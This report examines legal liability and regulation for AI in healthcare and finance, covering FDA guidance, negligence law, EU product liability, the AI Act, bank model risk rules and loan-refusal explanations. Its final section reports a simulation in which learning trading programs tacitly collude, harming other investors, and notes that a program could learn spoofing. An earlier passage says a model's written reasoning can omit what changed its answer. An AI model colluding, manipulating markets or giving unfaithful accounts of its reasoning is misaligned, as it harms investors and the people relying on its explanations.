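The "basis" for a language model's recommendation could mean the evidence for it or whatever produced it. The model could give evidence by quoting the relevant lines from the patient's notes and citing a current guideline, and a doctor could check both. But its written reasoning is a poor guide to what produced the answer, since it can leave out a hint that changed the answer. The FDA's recommendations cover some of each meaning. The developer of a general-purpose model would find them hard to meet, because it can hardly describe the training text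 in a way that lets doctors judge whether the text represents their patients.

Covington notes that the FDA has not directly explained how AI products could meet the criteria, or how it will regulate medical chatbots for doctors. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. One idea is to test the devices' competence much as doctors' competence is tested, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says that the FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

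Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Their argument is reasonable for testing before sale, but a developer can't see whether a doctor ignored an obvious symptom.

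### Who can be liable

A patient harmed by wrong advice may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the developer. A claim against the doctor usually alleges negligence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the English standard, which comes from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logical and defensible. The patient must show that the doctor fell below this standard and that the failure probably caused the harm.

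A hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence and for its own, for example if it buys software without checking that it suits local patients. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, says that NHS hospital trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which means they remain responsible even if they hand the work to someone else. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, thinks patients are far more likely to bring claims against the NHS body than against the developer. It advises hospitals to make sure their contracts let them recover from the developer any compensation they pay.

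Developers can face product liability claims, which don't require proof of negligence, but British law does not clearly treat AI as a product. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that clinicians could therefore bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the question, but the legal uncertainty is real. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, though most AI devices go through a less strict one.

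Opacity makes all these claims harder to prove, because the patient may not be able to find out why the software gave the advice. Berz argues that a hospital or developer should not benefit from this difficulty. If it failed to keep or disclose records that it controlled, a court can infer that the records would have hurt its case. NHS Resolution tells hospitals to record which version of each tool they were using at any given time. Without such a record, nobody could rerun the right version on the patient's data.

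### Correct and incorrect advice, followed and rejected

Suppose software advises a family doctor on whether a patient with a persistent cough needs an urgent referral for suspected lung cancer. The patient does have cancer, so the correct advice is to refer her.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "refer" | She gets prompt treatment and has little reason to sue | Her diagnosis is late, and the doctor must justify ignoring a warning |
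| Incorrect: "no referral" | Her diagnosis is late, and the doctor must justify relying on the software | She gets prompt treatment and has little reason to sue |

If a doctor rejected advice that later proved correct, the warning is on record. The doctor could still have had a good reason to reject it, such as a recent clear scan that the software had not received. Berz argues that failing to defer to a machine is not negligent just because the machine is more accurate on average. A duty to rely on it would arise only if the hospital or another institution had endorsed the tool and doctors had enough information to judge when to use it.

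If the doctor followed incorrect advice, the court would ask whether relying on it was reasonable. Relying on it was probably unreasonable if the patient was coughing up blood and any competent doctor would have referred her, but it may have been reasonable if her symptoms were mild and the hospital had tested the software on similar patients. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which discusses EU law, notes that doctors are not automatically liable for technical faults in their equipment. The patient might sue the developer instead, but a single wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, since even good software makes mistakes.

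A doctor's liability often depends less on whether the AI's advice was correct than on whether it matched normal practice. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the possible combinations of the two in a 2019 article. If the usual guideline is to wait three weeks and the software correctly says to refer the patient now, a doctor who waits will probably not be liable, even though the delay harms the patient. But a doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong may well be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a system that is better than current practice.

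This could change as use of the software becomes normal. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* suggests that not using a validated tool may become negligent once evidence shows that it is superior and professional bodies have endorsed it. Under *Bolitho*, a court could also decide that refusing to use it was no longer logical.

Even then, the patient would have to prove that the software would probably have made a difference. In the Swedish MASAI trial, sensitivity was 73.8% with double reading and 80.5% with AI support. For every 1,000 cancers, double reading would miss 262 and AI-supported reading 195. If AI support found everything that double reading found, the share of the missed cancers that it would also have found is:

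(262 − 195) / 262 = 26%

A woman whose cancer two radiologists had missed could not win on this figure alone, because English courts require a probability of more than 50%. Running the software on her old scan would give better evidence, since a high score would show that the software would have raised a warning. She would still have to show that a radiologist would have acted on the warning, and the trial's radiologists often did not recall women in the highest-risk group.

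### Experiments with mock jurors

In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care more favourably than those who rejected one, but they did not similarly favour doctors who rejected a recommendation for non-standard care. Jurors may therefore be more open to non-standard AI advice than the analysis by Price and colleagues suggests.

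Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About 73% sided with the patient when AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the effect, at least for the brain bleed.

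The result about false alarms matters because jurors learn about only one alert, which they know was correct. A doctor who ignored one correct alert from a model like Epic's first sepsis model may also have rightly dismissed many false ones. Participants in both studies read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people tend to react than of how often doctors would lose in court.

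### Claims so far

According to Sánchez, Daniel Sokol wrote in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying the use of AI in patient care as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had also received referrals about doctors misusing AI. No court has established that AI caused the harm in these claims, and it may turn out to have had no effect. Sokol advised doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice with reasons other than that the system gave it, and to write those reasons down.

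American courts also have few precedents on injuries involving AI. In a 2024 review, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to software of any kind, and few of them involved AI.

Regulators can act against a developer even if no patient has been injured. The Medical Protection Society's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* mentions the case of Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with the company over its claims that the software hardly ever made serious errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its accuracy figures to customers.

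The best-known American lawsuit concerns payment for care. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. The families say UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to stop paying for nursing-home care that doctors considered necessary. The company says the program helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

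The lawsuit alleges that the program has an error rate of over 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. That figure is misleading because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the lawsuit. If UnitedHealth stopped paying for 100,000 patients, 200 would appeal and about 180 would win. The other 99,800 decisions might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many who could have won may have been too ill to try.

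In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The remaining claims depend on who made those decisions, so the families could win without learning how the algorithm worked. Medicare officials had told insurers in February 2024 that they could use such predictions to help them decide on coverage, but could not end a patient's care based on a prediction alone.

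A doctor's signature on a decision doesn't show that the doctor made it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system compared diagnoses with lists of approved tests. The doctors could have understood this simple logic, but they had no time to check whether its result was right for each patient.

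### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the developer was careless.

Suppose a patient believes that a fault in a hospital's diagnostic software delayed her treatment. The directive makes her claim easier to prove in several steps:

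1. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective. It must do the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
3. If she still faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of these she cannot fully prove.
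4. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and says that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that they face difficulty proving their case. Opacity, which usually helps the developer under ordinary rules of proof, can therefore help the patient. How much it helps will depend on the meaning courts give to "likely", which the directive doesn't define and countries may interpret differently.

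Developers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. The time limit for claims over injuries that are slow to appear rises from 10 years to 25. This addresses a problem that NHS Resolution sees in current British law, where product liability may not cover delayed harm.

The EU's new product liability rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which leaves much of the software now in hospitals under the old rules. They also don't cover a doctor's own mistakes, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

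### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it calls high-risk, which include medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the duties of these systems' developers, including managing risks, using representative data, keeping records and maintaining accuracy.

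Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. These requirements don't rule out neural networks, because a developer can describe how well a network performs without explaining each output. Berz notes a concern that the transparency rules often leave out clinicians. A hospital could receive detailed instructions that its doctors never see. The Act's separate right to an explanation matters more for borrowers.

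Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. But as Sánchez points out, a doctor can satisfy a requirement for human involvement by signing off on a recommendation without examining it. The experiments with radiologists showed that even attentive reviewers miss errors, so a hospital that complies with the Act would still need to measure whether its oversight works.

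An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. Sánchez gives the new dates for the two groups of high-risk systems. Credit scoring is in the group listed in Annex III.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, including most medical devices with AI | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

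Annex III also lists a few health-related uses, such as emergency triage and pricing health insurance, so some hospitals and insurers may face the earlier date. Until the new duties apply, medical AI in the EU remains subject to the existing device rules. Berz notes that these rules require an outside body to review most diagnostic AI before sale.

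## Responsibility for automated decisions in finance

Bank supervisors, unlike the FDA, seldom review a lending model before a firm starts using it. They expect each bank to test and monitor its own models, and they check how well it does this. People who are refused a loan have a separate legal right to an explanation. Investors who lose money in an AI-run fund usually have to show that someone misled them or broke a contract to recover their losses.

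### American guidance on model risk

Model risk management is how a financial firm tests, documents and monitors the models it relies on. From 2011, the main American text on it was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. According to *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026), the letter called for documents that an independent person could follow, traceable inputs and outputs, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed reviewers who can get a model changed.

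On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of the old method. Suppose a bank wants to use several hundred decision trees to decide on personal loans. A bank that followed the guidance would:

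1. Record the model in an inventory, with enough detail to understand its risks.
2. Judge how much a failure would matter, given the size of the loan book and the purpose of the model.
3. Have experts validate the model, usually before its first use, by examining its design and comparing its predictions with actual repayments.
4. Limit its use, for example to small loans, if it has to start work before validation is complete.
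5. Keep monitoring it, and adjust or rebuild it if its predictions get worse.

Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error had the expertise but lacked the standing to force a correction.

This guidance allows banks to use opaque models. When reviewers cannot easily judge a model by its theory, they may measure its interpretability or compare it with other models. Comparing it with a readable scorecard seems especially useful, because the bank would learn how many decisions the extra complexity changes and whether it improves them.

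The new guidance is looser than SR 11-7, which called for a review of every model at least once a year. It lets banks decide when to review their models, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds that ignoring the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

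State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may raise AI with smaller banks more often. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The federal guidance also excludes fixed rules and ordinary software that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would not have covered Knight Capital's faulty order system even if Knight had been a bank.

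### Outside vendors and language models

Many banks buy models from suppliers that keep the code secret. Under the guidance, the bank should still validate such a model by learning what it can about the design and training data and by comparing predictions with results. Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in much the same way.

This works less well for a small lender. If a bank makes 500 loans a year and 3% of borrowers default, it sees 15 defaults a year. It would need more than 20 years to collect as many defaults as the Michigan hospital needed sepsis cases for a reasonably precise test. It would have to rely on the supplier's figures or pool its records with other banks. Evite and colleagues also mention the European Parliament's concern that one failure could spread because many institutions depend on the same few technology suppliers.

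The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It therefore covers the bank's decision trees but not a language model that turns their output into a refusal letter, even though the language model may get the reasons wrong. The bank has to choose its own controls for the language model.

On November 4, 2026, following a recent executive order, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. The OCC does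 acknowledge that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that a system has broken the law.

A bank also needs records to find out what went wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Loan officers keep formal authority over lending, but the customer follows the advice before any of them sees the case. Investigators would need to know which version of the chatbot was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who had approved it. At many firms, these facts are scattered across logs, configuration files and emails. A bank could keep these records organized without understanding how the model works.

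### Supervisors in Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, includes AI in its ordinary rules for models. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* sets out five principles, but the final policy covers only banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* explains that the PRA extended the policy to those banks' stress-testing models in April 2026.

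The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, warns that explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME are "likely to mislead" users about which inputs matter, because they assume the inputs are unrelated, which they seldom are in lending. The warning is too broad, since some versions of SHAP allow for related inputs, but it should worry a lender that takes its reasons for refusals from such a method.

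The PRA had also found banks listing AI models as low in complexity when their own policies put such models at medium or above. It thought checks every six months might be too infrequent for a model that keeps recalibrating itself. It suggested having an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, has relied on existing rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, which LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes as help in applying those rules to AI. In November the FCA added its expectations for AI agents. Firms seem content with this approach. In an April 2026 letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, reported that most participants in the Bank's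 AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. The approach may still lead to enforcement, because lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies.

British law also makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. If a lending model causes a breach of the rules, the regulator can penalise the executive in charge for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, and need not show that the executive understood the model. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, on a July 2026 review for the FCA, says this regime will stay unchanged, though the law firm expects clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

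Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, consider overall accountability more important than human review of each output. The experiments with doctors give this view some support, since a reviewer can make an accurate system's results worse.

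Canada's bank supervisor covers AI in its main guideline on model risk, which was issued in September 2025 and takes effect in May 2027. American banks have separate texts for traditional models and generative AI, and the one on generative AI is addressed to examiners.

### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan from a lender that uses a scorecard and requires 80 points. She scores 55, and the lender refuses her.

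| Fact about the applicant | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Time in job | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Income | 28 | 23 | None |
| Total | 55 | 85 | |

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give her the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot simply state that her score was too low. The official commentary describes the comparison in the table as one acceptable way to find the reasons. In her case, the reasons are her card balances and her payment history.

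The lender does not have to tell her how to qualify. She might reasonably pay down her cards and apply again, but full marks for an average balance would bring her only to 75 points. To qualify, she would also need an average payment history, which would bring her to 87.

A model made of several hundred decision trees has no separate points to compare, so the lender has to use a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and another method might produce different reasons. The law still requires the lender to give the reasons that actually affected the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so. A 2023 circular added that lenders cannot simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If the model lowered the woman's score because of particular kinds of spending, "purchasing history" would probably be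 too vague.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general move away from guidance. The withdrawal gives lenders little protection, whether or not the two circulars still stand, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only explain.

States can also bring cases. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its automated lending model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that it had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for denying them loans.

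### What European borrowers can ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect a person. A company can use such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as when a contract requires it or the person has agreed. The person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result, and can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

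These rights used to have a gap. A credit agency could say it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A person refused a loan had asked SCHUFA how it reached the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

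A lender can still try to avoid the rule by having an employee consider each application. Whether that works should depend on what the employee does. An employee who accepts nearly every computer recommendation within seconds is drawing strongly on the score, regardless of the lender's procedures.

In February 2025 the same court decided how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked why and received information that, if anything, suggested good credit.

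The court ruled that the company must explain, in terms an ordinary person can understand, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

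The court's suggestion suits opaque models well. A lender can change the refused woman's card balances and payment history in the model's input, run the model again and see whether she passes. Unlike a list of weighted factors, the result directly shows how the model behaves. But it is only a partial explanation, because other changes might also have led to approval, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

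The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may matter most when a person made the final decision with a computer's help. The Act's rules for credit scoring have been postponed and do not apply yet.

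The table compares four replies that the woman might receive.

| Reply | US lending law | GDPR, if the decision was automated | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| The model's complete formula | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| "High card balances and missed payments" | Enough, if these were the main reasons | Probably not enough | Probably not enough, as it omits the system's role |
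| The same reasons, the role of the automated score, and the changes that would have led to approval | Enough, if the reasons are accurate | Probably enough | Probably enough |

Since November 20, 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers in the EU a more specific right. If a lender uses an automated system to assess someone for an ordinary consumer loan, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it. The directive does not cover mortgages. A human review could help the woman if the missed payment was a bank's mistake, since an employee could check it, but it would help her less if the reviewer only looked at the same score again.

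### A lawsuit over an AI-run fund

Investors generally have no comparable right to know why a fund bought or sold something. The best-known dispute over an AI-run fund was about what its seller had promised. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Raffaele Costa, the head of the investment firm Tyndaris, had described a system called K1 to the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li in 2017. K1 searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict movements in US stock futures. Li saw simulations with double-digit returns and agreed to let K1 manage $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed.

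K1 began trading Li's money in late 2017 and was soon losing regularly. On one day in February 2018 it lost more than $20 million. Li withdrew the money, and Tyndaris sued Li's company for $3 million in unpaid fees. The company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this.

A London court was due to hear the case in 2020, but the two sides reportedly settled first, so no judge decided how much a seller must know or disclose about such a system.

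The court could have decided the claim without a full account of K1's reasoning, by comparing what Costa said about the system and its testing with what the developers had built and tested. Opacity would have mattered more if Li had argued that a particular trade was careless. The one-day loss in February came from a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell after a fall of a certain size. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as the one Costa had described would not have triggered it. To test that argument, experts would have had to establish how K1 used the order, and a large loss alone could not show that anyone was at fault.

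### Rules about intent and programs that learn

Many rules on market abuse depend on what a trader meant to do. US futures law, for example, bans spoofing, which is placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. If a person writes a program to do this, the instructions are evidence of intent. If a program learns the same behaviour because it was profitable in training, there may be no such instructions, and the engineers may not know about it.

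Courts can deal with fixed programs by asking what the programmer knew. In a 2020 case in Singapore, a firm's program had sold a digital currency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the firm had exploited an obvious mistake. The court found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and ruled against the exchange. This approach works only if a person chose the program's behaviour.

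Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed how trading programs could coordinate without anyone choosing it. Their working paper, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in 2025, simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Each used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is, usually takes the best one, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates:

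New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + value of later profits)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. A trader who buys a lot on good news pushes up the price and reveals the news, so the traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. The following profits for a market with two traders are invented.

| | Other trader cautious | Other trader bold |
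|---|---|---|
| Trade cautiously | 5 | 3 |
| Trade boldly | 6 | 4 |

In any single round, a trader earns one more by trading boldly, whatever the other trader does. Two competing traders would therefore both trade boldly and earn 4 each. But the simulated programs often settled on cautious trading and earned more than they would have by competing.

The programs did this in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned to retaliate. If the price moved suddenly, suggesting that another program had traded boldly, the others traded boldly for a time. In the example, a bold trade gains 1 in the first round but loses 3 over the next three rounds of retaliation, for a net loss of 2.

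When random trading moved prices a great deal, the programs cooperated by a kind of shared mistake. Suppose bold trading earns 6 on average, but each trade brings either a gain of 26 or a loss of 14. A program has the correct estimate of 6, with α at 0.1, and then has one bad result. Leaving later profits aside, its new estimate is:

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−14) = 4

Cautious trading, at 5, now looks better. The program rarely trades boldly again, so it has few chances to correct the error. If every program learns this way, they all become cautious without having to punish one another. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

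In both cases other investors pay for the programs' extra profits, and prices reflect information less well. But the simulated market was much simpler than a real exchange, and nobody has shown that trading firms' programs behave like this. Some evidence comes from another market, German petrol stations, where economists found that profit margins rose at competing stations after they had apparently adopted pricing software.

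Either form of coordination would be hard to address under competition law, because US and EU law generally require some agreement or contact between firms. EU rules on market manipulation depend less on intent, since they also cover trading likely to give misleading signals. But a program that trades cautiously on accurate information doesn't clearly give such signals.

Investigators could find the retaliation without understanding the program. If the firm had kept the right version, they could feed it an unusual price and see whether it started trading boldly. They would find nothing with this test in the noisy market, where the programs only trade cautiously, as a firm might sensibly choose to do on its own. There, regulators would have to compare profits and prices with those of a competitive market, which they can seldom observe.

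Rules that require controls suit learning systems better than rules that depend on intent. In the EU and Britain, firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once. In the US, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block faulty orders, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital under that rule. The SEC's 2025 case against Two Sigma also concerned who could change the firm's models rather than how the models worked.

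These controls are good at stopping sudden failures, but a program that quietly earns too much would not trigger them. In 2023, the SEC proposed a broader rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.
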